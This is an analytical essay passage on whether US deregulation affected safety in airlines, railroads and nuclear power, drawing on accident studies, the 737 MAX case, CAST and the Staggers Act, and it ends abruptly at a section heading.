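The trend accounts for most of the improvement that Oster and Zorn found. The midpoints of their two periods are eight years apart, and a fall of 6.4% a year over that time comes to about 41%, compared with the 54% they measured. Rose attributes the long decline mainly to technology, such as jet engines, radar, autopilots, ground-proximity alarms, and better simulators for training pilots.

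The test is evidence against the disaster that critics predicted, but it can't prove that deregulation had no effect. Accident rates vary so much from year to year that a modest effect in either direction could go unnoticed. Other changes soon after 1978 may also have affected the rates, including the government's dismissal of more than 11,000 striking air traffic controllers in 1981.

Flying also became safer in the rest of the world. MIT's *Study: Flying keeps getting safer* (2024) describes research by Barnett and Jan Reig Torra on the worldwide risk of death per passenger boarding. That risk fell from 1 in 350,000 in 1968–77 to 1 in 750,000 in the following decade and 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–22, roughly halving every ten years. These figures include American flights, and many other countries later deregulated their own airlines, so they are not a clean comparison group. Still, most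 governments controlled fares and routes throughout the first halving, so it is hard to argue that flying needed deregulation to become safer.

Some critics accepted the accident figures but expected safety to decline later. At a 1987 conference, they argued that airlines had built up a safety margin by exceeding the rules and were now using it up. A presidential commission found no evidence for this in April 1988, but it was too early to settle the matter. The later record is more convincing, since by 2018–22 the risk of death in the group of countries that includes the United States was about 1 in 80 million boardings.

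### Entrant carriers

The best evidence that deregulation did some harm comes from entrants, the airlines that began scheduled interstate service after 1978. Barnett and Higgins put the risk of death at 1 in 870,000 flights on 19 entrants and 1 in 11.8 million on established airlines. Given the overall risk of 1 in 7.4 million, entrants must have flown about 5% of the flights and accounted for about 40% of the risk. Barnett and Higgins concluded that deregulation had made the average flight about 60% more dangerous than it would otherwise have been.

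That conclusion depends on very few crashes. Only three of the 19 entrants had any passenger deaths, and each had one fatal accident. According to Oster and Zorn, the entrants would have been expected to have about one fatal accident based on the established airlines' record. Entrants as safe as the established airlines would still have had three or more between them by chance roughly one time in 20.

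The accident rate for new entrants also depends on which airlines count as entrants. World Airways, which had one of the fatal accidents, was new to scheduled flights but had long experience flying charters with the same type of aircraft. Grouping it with People Express, a completely new company, makes it hard to tell whether inexperience was the problem.

Total accidents, which are more common, show no such gap. Adib Kanafani and Theodore Keeler studied 25 entrants and found no significant difference from established airlines in accident rates or FAA inspection ratings. William Evans studied 105 airlines and found that entrants had fewer than half as many accidents as established airlines under similar conditions, perhaps because the FAA watched newly certified airlines more closely.

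Entrants may have had about as many accidents as other airlines but more severe ones. Rose found that airlines with more flying experience had fewer fatal accidents, but that experience made little difference to accidents overall. Oster and Zorn found that pilot error caused 0.60 accidents per million departures at entrants and 0.16 at the largest established airlines, which would fit with entrants having less experienced crews. However, the entrants' figure is based on only two accidents.

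McKenzie objects that Barnett and Higgins assumed deregulation did not make the established airlines safer. Those airlines grew after 1978, and the extra experience may have helped them. He adds that the government was already loosening its controls before the Act and might have let in some new airlines anyway. Both points are reasonable, though neither shows that the new airlines were safe. Even if Barnett and Higgins were right about the 60%, the average flight after deregulation was still about three times as safe as before.

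### Profits and accidents

Competition could also have made established airlines less safe by reducing their profits. Rose tested this in a 1990 study of 35 airlines from 1957 to 1986. An operating margin 5 percentage points higher, such as 10% instead of 5%, was associated with about 5% fewer accidents the following year and over 15% fewer fatal accidents. Evans found a similar result for total accidents among nearly 100 airlines.

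The link was strongest at small and medium-sized airlines and may not exist at the largest. Rose suggests that big airlines can borrow more easily in a bad year, and that the public and the FAA may know more about how safe those airlines are. Earlier studies had found no link, possibly because they covered only a few large airlines.

These results support the critics' argument that airlines short of money are less careful. But poor management could cause both losses and accidents, and a correlation between profits and later accidents can't fully rule that out.

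Even if low profits cause accidents, deregulation would have made flying more dangerous only if it reduced profits. McKenzie doubts that it did. Before deregulation, airlines could not compete on fares, so they competed on meals, films and other comforts, which used up much of their profit. He cites several studies that found the industry more efficient and more profitable after deregulation. Rose also found no link between profits and accidents for the industry as a whole. The danger was probably greatest at individual airlines in financial trouble, and an industry average could easily hide it.

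### Commuter airlines

Once jet airlines could drop unprofitable routes, commuter airlines, which flew mostly propeller aircraft with 60 or fewer seats, took over many flights to small towns. Per boarding, commuter passengers were about three times as likely to die in 1979–85 as passengers on the largest established airlines. Some critics called commuter airlines 10 to 30 times as dangerous as jets, but they based that figure on deaths per passenger mile. This measure makes long jet flights look safer than they are, because most accidents happen near the ground. Oster reports that cruising takes up 57% of flight time but accounts for only 6% of accidents.

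| Commuter airlines, by size | Passenger deaths per million boardings, 1970–78 | 1979–85 | 1986–88 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 largest | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.12 |
| 21st to 50th | 3.27 | 1.21 | 0.33 |
| All smaller ones | 13.32 | 4.08 | 4.67 |
| **Whole industry** | **2.65** | **1.27** | **0.38** |

The FAA's tighter rules for commuter airlines are a more likely cause of the improvement after 1978 than competition. That year, the FAA raised its requirements for pilots, training, maintenance and equipment, after an effort that had begun in the early 1970s and had nothing to do with deregulation. The death rate at smaller airlines fell by roughly two-thirds. It barely changed at first at the 20 largest airlines, which already did most of what the new rules required. Competition would probably have affected the large airlines too.

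Travellers who lost their jet service faced a smaller increase in risk than would be expected from the industry averages, because the replacement flights were usually run by larger commuter airlines and made fewer stops. On the 60 routes Oster and Zorn studied, the risk rose from about 0.60 to 0.87 deaths per million trips, after allowing for the extra landings on the old jet flights. The number of weekday flights more than doubled, which attracted people who used to drive. Driving carried a risk of between 1.9 and 2.3 deaths per million trips.

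### Lives saved on the roads

The same reasoning applies nationally. If deregulation made flying cheaper and people flew instead of driving, it could have saved lives even without making aircraft safer. Estimates of the number of lives saved vary enormously.

| Estimate | Travel that moved from road to air, per year | Road deaths avoided per year |
|---|---|---|
| McKenzie and John Warner | 43 billion vehicle miles | about 1,700 |
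| Bylow and Savage | about 9.5 billion vehicle miles | 205–307 |
| McKenzie, using FAA assumptions | about 3 billion passenger miles | 27 |

Rose found the largest estimate implausible. With two people in each car, 43 billion vehicle miles would become 86 billion passenger miles by air. Total airline traffic grew by only about 70 billion passenger miles from 1975 to 1980, and by 140 billion from 1975 to 1985. Most of that growth would have had to come from people flying instead of driving, and little from trips they would not otherwise have made. But Rose calculated that an effect one-fifth as large would still save over 300 lives a year, which is more than the number of passengers who died on US airlines in any of the previous ten years.

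Bylow and Savage (1991), in *The Effect of Airline Deregulation on Automobile Fatalities*, reached a similar number with a more careful method. They estimated that deregulation cut fares by 8.6% and increased flights by 6.7%, then used the past relationship between air travel and driving to work out how many car journeys this replaced. They counted only the types of road used for long trips. They also adjusted for the lower risk of typical airline passengers, many of them aged 30 to 50, who are about 24% less likely than the average driver to die on the road.

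Their estimate still depends on only 24 years of national data, in which several causes changed together, and the increase in flights could have been due to chance. The lowest estimate relies on the judgement of industry experts, who told the FAA that only 5% of new air travel came from people who would have driven. The true figure is very uncertain, but a saving of 200 to 300 lives a year seems more credible than 1,700. That would be two to three times the average annual deaths in US commercial aviation in the 1980s. The gain came from lower fares, so it is evidence that competition can save lives but not that it makes companies more careful.

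### The record up to 2026

A single bad year is weak evidence of a trend. Worldwide, airlines had seven fatal accidents in 2024, up from one in 2023, but the total accident rate in 2024 was still lower than the average of the previous five years, according to IATA (2025), the airlines' trade association.

On 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter and an American Airlines regional jet collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people on board. It was the deadliest US aviation accident since November 2001, according to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026), which blamed failures at the FAA and the Army. Funk's *Army finds systemic failures behind DC midair collision* (2026) reports that the helicopter's route passed directly beneath the path of landing airliners, with as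 little as 75 feet between them. The FAA had data on repeated close encounters there and did not act in time.

The DCA midair collision differed from the crashes that critics of deregulation had predicted. In *The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (Homendy, 2026), the board's chairwoman told the Senate that the jet's pilots were qualified and probably not tired, and that investigators found no mechanical fault in the aircraft.

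Competition may also have contributed through airline schedules. The NTSB lists "airline scheduling practices" among the contributing factors because they strained the controllers. The airport had a limit of 67 scheduled take-offs and landings an hour. But some airlines bunched their flights at the beginning and end of two-hour blocks, and traffic sometimes reached 80 or more an hour, according to NTSB slides (2026). About 90 seconds before the collision, one controller was handling 12 aircraft.

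An airline that schedules a flight at a busy time gets the extra passengers, while the added risk falls on everyone in the air nearby. Passengers could not remove this externality by switching airlines, even if they cared a great deal about safety. The government also helped create the congestion. Congress added five daily round trips at the airport in 2024 (The Washington Times, 2026). After the crash, the FAA cut arrivals from 36 an hour to 26, then raised them to 30 by January 2026 (Malay Mail, 2026). By October, the FAA had still not carried out about a third of the NTSB's recommendations to it. The House and Senate had passed separate safety bills but not agreed on a final version.

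Most other recent crashes provide little evidence about competition between passenger airlines. The Associated Press' *A look at recent deadly aviation accidents in the US* (2026) lists three accidents that killed 21 people within days of each other in June 2026, but they involved a business jet, a B-52 bomber and a plane full of skydivers. Carter's *NTSB chief details 'utter devastation' in deadly Amazon Air crash* (2026) reports that in September an Amazon Air plane hit a van at Miami airport, broke through the fence and struck an SUV outside. Cargo airlines compete too, but the early reports did not establish why the plane crashed.

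The 2025 crash of a commuter plane off Alaska, which killed all ten people on board, comes closest to what the critics feared. The plane's operator had a history of overweight flights, according to ABC News' *Probe cites history of overweight flights, inadequate oversight in deadly crash* (2026). Carrying more weight can bring in more money per flight, which would tempt an airline with or without competitors. Investigators also found that oversight of the operator had been inadequate.

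## Why airlines had reasons to stay safe

US airlines kept getting safer after 1978, mainly because of federal safety rules, the danger that crews shared with their passengers, and the willingness of rival airlines to learn from each other's mistakes. Passenger choice probably wasn't the cause, since passengers could rarely tell which airline was safer and airlines rarely told them. None of the three main causes stopped Boeing from selling a dangerous aircraft in the 2010s.

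### Why airlines don't advertise safety

According to Savage in *Competition on the Basis of Safety?*, carmakers advertise their five-star safety ratings, but US airlines usually don't even hint that they are safer than a rival. This is an expert's observation, not a count of advertisements. Airlines do boast as a group that flying keeps getting safer.

In theory, airlines' silence about safety is puzzling. Passengers probably differ in how much they would pay for safety. If passengers could see how safe each airline was, one airline could offer extra safety at a high fare and another could offer less at a low fare. In Savage's model, both would earn more than if they were equally safe, because they would not have to compete on price for the same passengers.

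In practice, passengers have little evidence for comparing airlines' safety. *Airline Safety*, published in 1979, compared the fatal accident records of the 18 main US airlines and found smaller differences than chance alone would produce. Laboratories can crash cars to compare their safety, but an airline may go decades between fatal crashes. An airline that advertised its record would also remind people that planes crash, which might put them off flying altogether. Savage thinks airlines hint at their safety instead, such as by praising their mechanics' experience, and find it easier to compete on schedules and frequent-flyer points.

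Some intercontinental routes are an exception. From 2000 to 2007, the risk of death per flight was about 1 in 14 million on airlines from rich countries and 1 in 800,000 on airlines from the poorest group of countries. Savage suggests studying whether passengers who can choose between such airlines take the difference into account.

An airline that can't charge for extra safety still saves its own share of the cost of any crash it prevents. Suppose a crash costs the airline $200 million, and a new procedure cuts the chance of one from 1 in 5 million flights to 1 in 10 million. The expected cost of crashes falls from $40 a flight to $20, so the airline gains if the procedure costs less than $20 a flight, even if passengers never hear of it. But if the total cost of a crash, to the airline and everyone else, is $1 billion, the procedure is worth $100 a flight. An airline that considers only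 its own costs would reject the procedure if it cost between $20 and $100 a flight.

### What a crash costs the company

Insurance covers most of the direct costs of a crash, but airlines can't insure against losing passengers, as Borenstein and Zimmerman point out in *Market Incentives for Safe Commercial Airline Operation* (1988). Economists have mostly measured these uninsured losses through share prices, because a fall after a crash reflects the profits investors expect the company to lose. Rose collected the main results.

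| Crashes | Whose shares | Average fall | Approximate loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 62 fatal accidents with passengers on board, 1962–85 | The airline's | 1.3% in one day | $12 million |
| 34 fatal accidents involving pilot error, 1964–87 | The airline's | 2.3% in two days | $31 million |
| 19 accidents involving aircraft faults | The manufacturer's | 4% in five days | $21 million |
| DC-10 crash in Chicago, 1979 | McDonnell Douglas's | 10% in four days | $100 million |

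The first row comes from Borenstein and Zimmerman, who call such losses small compared with the total social cost of an accident. Even if each life is valued at $2 million, the cost of 50 deaths would be $100 million.

Mark Mitchell and Michael Maloney, whose 1989 study supplied the second row, also examined 22 crashes that were not the airline's fault. Share prices fell about half as much as after at-fault crashes, but the estimates are too rough to show that investors distinguished between the two kinds. Although insurance premiums mostly followed the whole industry's safety record, an airline at fault for a crash paid about $10 million more in total, which accounts for a third to a half of the fall in its market value.

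Passengers reacted weakly to crashes. Borenstein and Zimmerman found almost no loss of traffic after crashes from 1960 to 1977. They estimated that after 13 crashes from 1978 to 1985, airlines lost the equivalent of 10% to 15% of one month's traffic, mostly within two months, though this loss could be due to chance. The estimate is hard to interpret because it implies over $100 million in lost revenue per crash, far more than the fall in share values. A study of Taiwanese airlines found a larger loss, about 22% of monthly traffic for two and a half months.

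Reputation may matter even if passengers react weakly to crashes. If airlines took care because passengers would desert any airline they caught neglecting safety, the crashes that still happened would mostly be bad luck, and passengers would have little reason to react to them. Rose concludes that studies of crashes can't distinguish this from a world in which passengers don't know which airlines are dangerous.

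Crashes also had little lasting effect on bookings for the DC-10, a McDonnell Douglas jet. Researchers who compared 18 routes in the six months before and after the 1979 Chicago crash found no consistent shift away from the plane. After another DC-10 crashed at Sioux City, Iowa, in 1989, about one in three travellers who would normally have booked a DC-10 on the 14 routes studied avoided it during the first two weeks. After eight weeks, bookings were within 10% of their earlier level.

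The manufacturer's heavy losses in 1979 may therefore have had more to do with the regulator's actions than with passengers' reactions. McDonnell Douglas's shares fell by a further 10% when the FAA withdrew the DC-10's certificate and grounded every DC-10 in the country. Shares in American Airlines, whose plane had crashed, fell 5.3% on that news. Shares in other airlines with DC-10s fell 2.9%, while those in airlines without them were unaffected. Investors could foresee cancelled flights and expensive repairs whatever passengers thought of the aircraft. After the 1989 crash, the FAA did not ground the fleet, and McDonnell Douglas's shares moved with the rest of the market. Rose warns that the evidence can't settle whether reputation or regulation had the greater effect.

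Brookings' *Airlines are safer than ever* argues that market pressure closed Air Florida after a crash in the Potomac River and forced ValuJet to re-emerge as AirTran after a crash in the Everglades. These cases fit Savage's view that passengers can recognise a "notorious" airline even if they can't rank ordinary ones. But Air Florida survived for more than two years after its crash, and the FAA had grounded ValuJet for over three months. In *Market forces and airline safety*, Scheraga and Ornstein attribute the share-price movements to short-term trading and argue that such movements give airlines no direct reason to be safer.

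### Rules, inspectors and crews

Public fear of flying probably did more to keep airlines safe through politics than through ticket sales. In the year to September 1989, the New York Times ran 51 front-page stories about the dangers of commercial jets, or 138 per 1,000 deaths. It ran seven about cancer, or 0.02 per 1,000 deaths. Rose suggests that this preoccupation may ultimately explain the airlines' high standards.

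Airlines also had to satisfy the FAA before they could compete. The agency approves aircraft designs, licenses pilots, inspects airlines and can shut down unsafe ones. It watches bankrupt airlines more closely, since they might be tempted to cut safety spending, according to the White House budget office's *Detailed Information on the FAA Aviation Safety Assessment*. Since March 2018, every scheduled US airline has needed a formal system for finding hazards, with a named executive responsible for safety.

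The NTSB, a separate federal agency, investigates every civil aviation accident, as its chairwoman, Homendy, told the Senate. Because it doesn't run the system it investigates, it can blame the regulator as well as the airline, as it did after the 2025 collision over Washington.

Deaths at smaller commuter airlines fell sharply after the FAA tightened their requirements in 1978, which is the best evidence that the rules mattered. But inspectors can become too close to the companies they inspect. Stimpson and McCabe (2008), in *Managing Risks in Civil Aviation*, describe a congressional investigation into complaints by the FAA's own inspectors that the agency had knowingly let Southwest fly at least 117 aircraft in breach of safety requirements.

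Pilots have a more personal reason for care, since they are on the plane. The airline, its crew and its passengers all lose if the plane crashes, which makes a crash different from a factory polluting its neighbours' water. People on the ground are also in danger, though they have no say in the risks taken. Crews and managers don't always agree about how much risk is acceptable, either. Moses and Savage cite a 1986 survey by the pilots' union that reported more postponed repairs and pressure on some captains to fly with broken equipment.

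Large airlines may also have monitored the safety of smaller ones that flew under their names. From 1970 to 1980, the commuter airlines in the Allegheny network had a safety record as good as the jet airlines', although commuter airlines in general were much more dangerous. Rose doubts that easier routes and better aircraft fully explain this. Allegheny had a reason to insist on higher standards because a partner's crash could have damaged its reputation.

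### How a report becomes a fix

From July 1994 to January 1997, US airlines had 13 major fatal accidents, which killed 841 people. The airlines' trade association, Boeing and the main pilots' union responded by forming a joint safety group in January 1997. Bozin's *Commercial Aviation Safety Team* explains that the worldwide rate at which crashes destroyed aircraft had been flat for a decade, while the number of jets was about to double. At that rate, the world would have had nearly one such crash a week by 2016. The government joined in 1998, and the group became the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST).

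Airlines compete for passengers, but they have little to gain from keeping safety lessons secret. Researchers have found little sign that an airline profits when a rival crashes. In Taiwan, traffic on other airlines temporarily fell by about 5% after a rival crashed. Because insurance premiums follow the industry's safety record, each airline also has an interest in the others' safety.

CAST began with crashes in which pilots flew a working aircraft into the ground. One team traced the chain of events in ten accident reports and listed 106 possible ways to break those chains. It scored each idea by how many accidents it might prevent. A second team assessed whether the best ideas were practical, affordable and quick enough to introduce without lengthy new rules. Eight projects remained, and the airlines and agencies agreed who would do what, by when and at what cost.

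Later projects drew more on mistakes that had not caused deaths. Since the late 1990s, pilots, mechanics and controllers have been able to report their errors, usually without punishment unless they were reckless. Airlines also analyse the data that aircraft record on routine flights. By 2018, the FAA's system for pooling this information covered 99% of US commercial airline operations (FAA, *Out Front on Airline Safety*, 2018).

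The agency gives the example of ground-proximity alarms. Pilots reported that the alarms sometimes sounded when there was no danger, which taught crews to ignore them. Analysts used the pooled data to find what set off the false alarms, CAST recommended two changes, and reports of false alarms fell. In another case, in 2017, a crew landed on a taxiway by mistake and reported it. They had seen only the taxiway lights because a flooded electrical box had put out the runway lights. If they had feared punishment, they might not have reported the mistake, and the next crew could have repeated it.

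CAST estimated in 2007 that accidents cost an average of $90 per US flight and that its plan would reduce this to $32. The plan would cost $540 million over 13 years and save more than $670 million every year. CAST chose projects partly for their high return, so these figures don't show that all safety spending pays for itself.

Safety information helps only if someone acts on it. Before the 2025 collision over Washington, the FAA had failed to act on its own data and on warnings from local controllers and helicopter operators. The NTSB also found that the Army had no programme to monitor flight data from helicopters operating near major airports. The FAA's *Air Carrier Roundtable Readout* describes work on using AI to analyse the pooled data. This may reveal warnings sooner, but the FAA would still have to act on them.

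### Whether the risk really fell by 83%

The FAA says that the risk of death on US commercial flights fell by 83% from 1998 to 2008, and credits CAST along with new aircraft and regulations, but it doesn't explain how it calculated that number. Robert Matthews, an FAA analyst, gave a lower figure in a 2007 article for the Flight Safety Foundation. CAST's experts had scored past accidents by severity and estimated how much each safety project would have reduced the risk of each one. They concluded from this model, rather than from a count of deaths, that the projects had removed 73% of the total risk.

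| Measure | Before | After | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAA's claim, 1998 to 2008 | Not given | Not given | 83% |
| CAST's model, to September 2007 | 100% of past risk | 27% | 73% |
| Fatal accidents per 100,000 departures, to 2007 | about 0.05 | 0.023 | about 54% |
| Deaths per 100 million people on board, 1997–2006 average to 2008 | 8.9 | 0.4 | 96% |
| Old trend in accidents, continued for ten years | 100% | 52% | 48% |

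The third row uses the budget office's figures. The FAA's target for 2007 was 0.010. If that target reflected the 80% cut that a White House commission called for in 1997, the starting rate was about 0.05, and the agency achieved about two-thirds of the intended cut. The next year, the FAA changed its measure to deaths per 100 million people. The result is far better by that measure, but 2008 was an unusually good year, and a single large crash could have reversed most of the fall.

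By all these measures, flying became much safer. But accidents had been falling by 6.4% a year before CAST existed, and ten more years at that pace would have nearly halved them. Crews were also already making fewer mistakes. In *Pilot error in air carrier mishaps*, Baker, Qiang and colleagues (2008) found that the share of mishaps involving pilot error fell from 42% in 1983–87 to 25% in 1998–2002. CAST is a good example of competitors cooperating on safety, and it probably helped, but it didn't cause the full 83% reduction.

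### The Boeing 737 MAX

In December 2010 Airbus announced the A320neo, a version of its most popular jet with engines that burned about 15% less fuel. Boeing was considering an entirely new aircraft, which would have taken years longer. In July 2011 American Airlines, a loyal Boeing customer, ordered 260 jets from Airbus. Within weeks, Boeing decided to put new engines on its 737 and called the result the MAX.

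Airlines wanted their 737 pilots to be able to fly the 737 MAX without simulator training. Boeing promised Southwest a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required that training, according to the House committee that investigated the MAX crashes. This gave Boeing a reason to present any change to the aircraft as small.

The new engines were larger and sat further forward, which tended to push the nose up in some manoeuvres. Boeing added software called MCAS to push it back down. MCAS relied on a single sensor that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If the sensor failed, the software could force the nose down repeatedly. Boeing left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the FAA let existing 737 pilots move to the MAX after a short computer course.

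The FAA also lets manufacturers' employees do much of the certification work on its behalf. They know the aircraft well, but they work for the company that wants the approval. In October 2015, while Boeing was developing the MAX, the US transport department's watchdog found that the FAA had no effective system for staffing its oversight of this work or directing it to the greatest risks (DOT Office of Inspector General, 2016). That finding was about delegation in general, but the House committee later found that Boeing employees acting for the FAA had failed to tell the agency about problems with the MAX.

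On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor reading set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia, and 189 people died. The FAA then estimated that the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime without a fix. It reminded pilots how to respond but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing changed the software. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in much the same way, killing 157 people.

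The protections that had worked elsewhere failed with the Boeing 737 MAX. Airlines are expert buyers, but they had rewarded Boeing for avoiding extra pilot training. Pilots shared the danger but didn't know about the MCAS flight-control software until after the first crash. Legal minimum standards offered weak protection because the FAA depended on Boeing for information. The two crashes killed 346 people, but statistics on US airline safety exclude these deaths because both airlines were foreign.

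Boeing paid far more than it could have saved. In January 2020 it put the cost at $18.6 billion, mostly for compensation to airlines and disruption to production. A year later, it agreed to pay over $2.5 billion, including $1.77 billion for airlines and $500 million for the families of the dead, to settle a criminal charge of deceiving the FAA. As with the DC-10, much of the loss came from regulators grounding the aircraft, for 20 months in the United States. A penalty that large should deter a company that expects to pay it. Savage notes that companies often can't tell how much a particular saving will increase the risk of a crash, and Boeing seems to have badly misjudged this one. Ignorance was only part of the problem, because Boeing also withheld test results from the FAA.

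Congress tightened certification in 2020, which greatly delayed the remaining versions of the MAX. The FAA approved the smallest in August 2026 (Digital Journal, *US regulators grant long-awaited Boeing 737 MAX 7 certificate*, 2026). The largest, which has an improved system for measuring the angle of the wing, followed in October (Boeing, 2026).

Quality problems continued. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight, and the FAA limited how many MAX jets Boeing could build. Boeing as a whole lost $551 million in the first nine months of 2026, less than a year earlier, according to the German news report *Boeing-Aktie bricht um zehn Prozent ein* (2026). It was delivering about 41 MAX jets a month and had postponed its target of 47 to early 2027 because it could not make wings fast enough. In late November, it still had to complete an FAA audit before delivering aircraft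 from a new 737 assembly line, as Johnsson and Ostrower reported in *Boeing clears key regulatory hurdle* (2026).

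## Railroads and nuclear plants after deregulation

Railroads and nuclear plants can lose money from safety failures even if their customers don't reward safety. A coal mine choosing a railroad cares about price and on-time delivery, and a household buying electricity usually doesn't know which power station made it. But a derailed train blocks the line, and a reactor that shuts down in an emergency has no electricity to sell. The owner therefore has its own incentive to prevent these failures, and safety can improve as a by-product of keeping equipment running. AI companies selling reliable services may share this motive.

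### Neglected track

After decades of improvement, American railroads became more dangerous in the years before deregulation. A federal agency controlled their prices, which kept them from undercutting trucks. It also made them keep running branch lines that had lost most of their traffic. By the late 1960s many railroads were short of money. The Penn Central, which made up a fifth of the industry, went bankrupt.

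A railroad in financial trouble could postpone track repairs more easily than it could cut wages or close lines. Railroads were also introducing heavier freight cars, so more rails broke and more trains derailed. According to Savage, tank cars ruptured in a series of accidents in 1969, with disastrous consequences for people living beside the tracks. Between 1975 and 1978, the rate of collisions and derailments caused by track defects rose by two-thirds.

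Railroad customers learned about bad track only when their goods arrived late or damaged. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Effects of Deregulation on Safety*, a 2001 review by University of Wisconsin researchers, describes the economist Golbe's study of railroads in the 1960s. Among railroads that were losing money, those with smaller losses had fewer accidents, but profit made little difference among profitable railroads. The study included only nine to sixteen unprofitable railroads, but the pattern resembles the link between low profits and accidents at smaller airlines.

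The Staggers Rail Act of 1980 let railroads set most of their own prices, sign private contracts with customers and drop unprofitable lines more easily. The Cato Institute's *Railroad Performance Under Staggers Act* describes this as only partial deregulation, because customers could still challenge some prices. By 1985, railroads were investing about 4.5 times as much in track each year as in 1975. Train accident rates had fallen by 68% by the early 2000s, according to *Impact of the Staggers Rail Act of 1980* by the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), the industry's safety regulator.

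Railroads also became more profitable. Their return on investment rose from an average of 2% in the 1970s to around 7%, even though their inflation-adjusted prices fell, because their costs fell sharply, especially for labour. They also faced fewer rival railroads. Mergers reduced the number of major railroads in North America from more than 40 in 1980 to seven in 2003. The Act therefore freed railroads to compete with trucks without reducing their profits, so the improvement in safety doesn't show that firms take more care when competition leaves them with less money.

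### The 89% estimate

Jerry Ellig and Patrick McLaughlin estimated in 2016 that the Staggers Act accounted for about 89% of the fall in the accident rate at large freight railroads from 1978 to 2013. The Mercatus Center's *The Regulatory Determinants of Railroad Safety* summarises their work. Accidents at these railroads fell from more than 11,000 a year to 1,867 while the distance travelled doubled, so the rate per mile fell by more than 90%.

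To separate the effects of economic and safety regulation, the two economists used software that counts words such as "must" and "prohibited" in federal rules and estimates which industries the rules affect. They compared the counts with railroads' accident rates. The number of safety restrictions quadrupled after 1975, but most of the improvement in accident rates came after the Staggers Act, and the economists concluded that additional safety rules had done relatively little since then.

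Accidents peaked in 1978, so part of the fall measured from that year only reversed a recent rise. The improvement also began too early for the Staggers Act to explain all of it. By 1981, a year after Congress passed the Act, railroads were already having fewer collisions and derailments than in 1975, but track investment didn't begin its steepest rise until 1982. A 1976 law had already loosened some controls and provided more than $4 billion in subsidies and loan guarantees, so money may have helped before the Staggers Act passed in 1980.

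Federal track inspections, by contrast, began to increase sharply after 1978, just as accidents started to fall. A count of words in the rulebook would not show that increase, since inspectors can enforce existing rules more strictly. Savage found that inspections and track investment rose so closely together from the early 1980s to the mid-1990s that their effects are difficult to separate.

The FRA itself explained that after deregulation the railroads "simply had the money" to do what its inspectors were asking. If repairs needed both the money and the inspectors, giving one of them 89% of the credit makes little sense.

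Railroads also did less switching, the sorting of freight cars in yards, which fell from 30% of train miles in the mid-1970s to about 11% in the early 2000s. Yards and sidings account for 70% of collisions and 60% of derailments. By a rough calculation, the decline in switching alone would have reduced the accident rate by between a quarter and a half, depending on whether those shares describe the beginning or the end of the period. The rate actually fell by about three-quarters from its 1978 level. Some of the decline in switching resulted from deregulation, which made it easier for railroads to combine routes and run whole trains of a single cargo. Deregulation may also have led to some of the investment in new technology, which struggling railroads had been slow to buy.

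Ellig and McLaughlin worked at the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University that favours free markets and has since cited their study in arguing against a proposed federal rule on railroads. Their estimate therefore needs careful checking, though the study appeared in an academic journal and its main conclusion has support elsewhere. Savage (2004) compared railroad workers' injuries with those in similar manufacturing jobs from 1973 to 2001, and found that railroad work became more dangerous before deregulation and much safer as the industry's finances recovered. The Act probably improved safety a great deal, but the evidence can't support a figure as precise as 89%.

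### Harm to people outside the railroad

The by-product explanation implies that railroads should improve most at preventing the accidents that cost them most. Derailments, which wreck track and cargo, fit this well. Deaths among trespassers on the tracks presumably cost a railroad much less, and their rate stopped falling in about 1975 and stayed roughly level through deregulation. Deaths at road crossings fell sharply, but they had been falling since 1967, and from the 1970s the federal government offered to pay 90% of the cost of gates and flashing lights.

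Deregulation may also have shifted some risk to the roads. Congress deregulated trucking prices in the same year, and the economist Kenneth Boyer estimated that the resulting shift of freight from trains to trucks caused at least 30 extra deaths a year. Another researcher, Jovanis, thought this estimate was too high because trucks compete with trains mainly over short distances. By the late 1990s railroads had increased their share of freight between cities, so the shift had probably reversed.

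Railroads have continued to get safer. Stout (2026), in *How the Railway Safety Act Risks Derailing Innovation*, reports that over the past two decades the train accident rate fell by more than 38%, and the rate of accidents involving hazardous materials by at least 61%. These figures don't reflect the severity of accidents, which can vary greatly. Stout's employer receives money from companies on both sides of the issues it studies.

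On 3 February 2023 a Norfolk Southern freight train derailed in East Palestine, Ohio, after a wheel bearing overheated. Some of its tank cars carried vinyl chloride, a toxic and flammable gas. About 2,000 people had to leave their homes, and three days later crews released and burned the gas for fear that a tank would explode. The NTSB later found that the release and burn were unnecessary. Nobody died in the derailment, but Norfolk Southern agreed to pay $600 million to settle claims by residents and businesses.

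A trackside detector about 20 miles earlier had measured the bearing at 103°F above the air temperature, but Norfolk Southern's rules did not require the crew to stop until a reading reached 170°F. A railroad's interest in keeping trains moving encourages it to prevent breakdowns, but it can also work against safety. Precautions that interrupt service, such as stopping a train for every warm bearing, delay deliveries and cost the company money.

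### What an idle reactor costs

Until the late 1990s, regulated utilities owned every commercial nuclear reactor in the United States. State regulators set electricity prices high enough to cover a utility's operating costs and give it a return on its investment. If a reactor broke down, the utility ran more expensive power stations and usually recovered the extra cost from customers. *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency* (Davis and Wolfram, 2011) describes such a utility as essentially indifferent to which of its power stations supplied the electricity.

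Many states then opened electricity generation to competition. Between 1999 and 2007, utilities sold 48 of the country's 103 reactors to independent companies that earned market prices for their electricity. These companies earn nothing from a reactor while it is shut down, but still pay most of its costs, including staff.

Davis and Wolfram use prices of $60 per megawatt-hour for electricity and $7 for fuel. At those prices, a 1,000-megawatt reactor earns about $53,000 an hour after fuel costs, so a 30-day shutdown would cost its owner about $38 million before any repairs. If $1 million of maintenance reduced the chance of such a shutdown by 5 percentage points, it would save $1.9 million on average and be worth doing. If the same work required an extra two-day shutdown, lost sales would add $2.5 million to its cost, and the owner would do better to wait until the next refuelling shutdown.

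Davis and Wolfram found that the sales raised output by about 10%, mainly because reactors shut down less often and for less time. *Electricity market deregulation and environmental regulation* (2019) later replicated the increase. But paying for output can have this effect without competition. In 1988 California began paying the owner of the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant a fixed price for each kilowatt-hour, and the plant ran substantially more of the time. Market prices changed how much reactor owners lost when a plant stopped, but did not make them race to launch a product first.

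### Whether the sold reactors became safer

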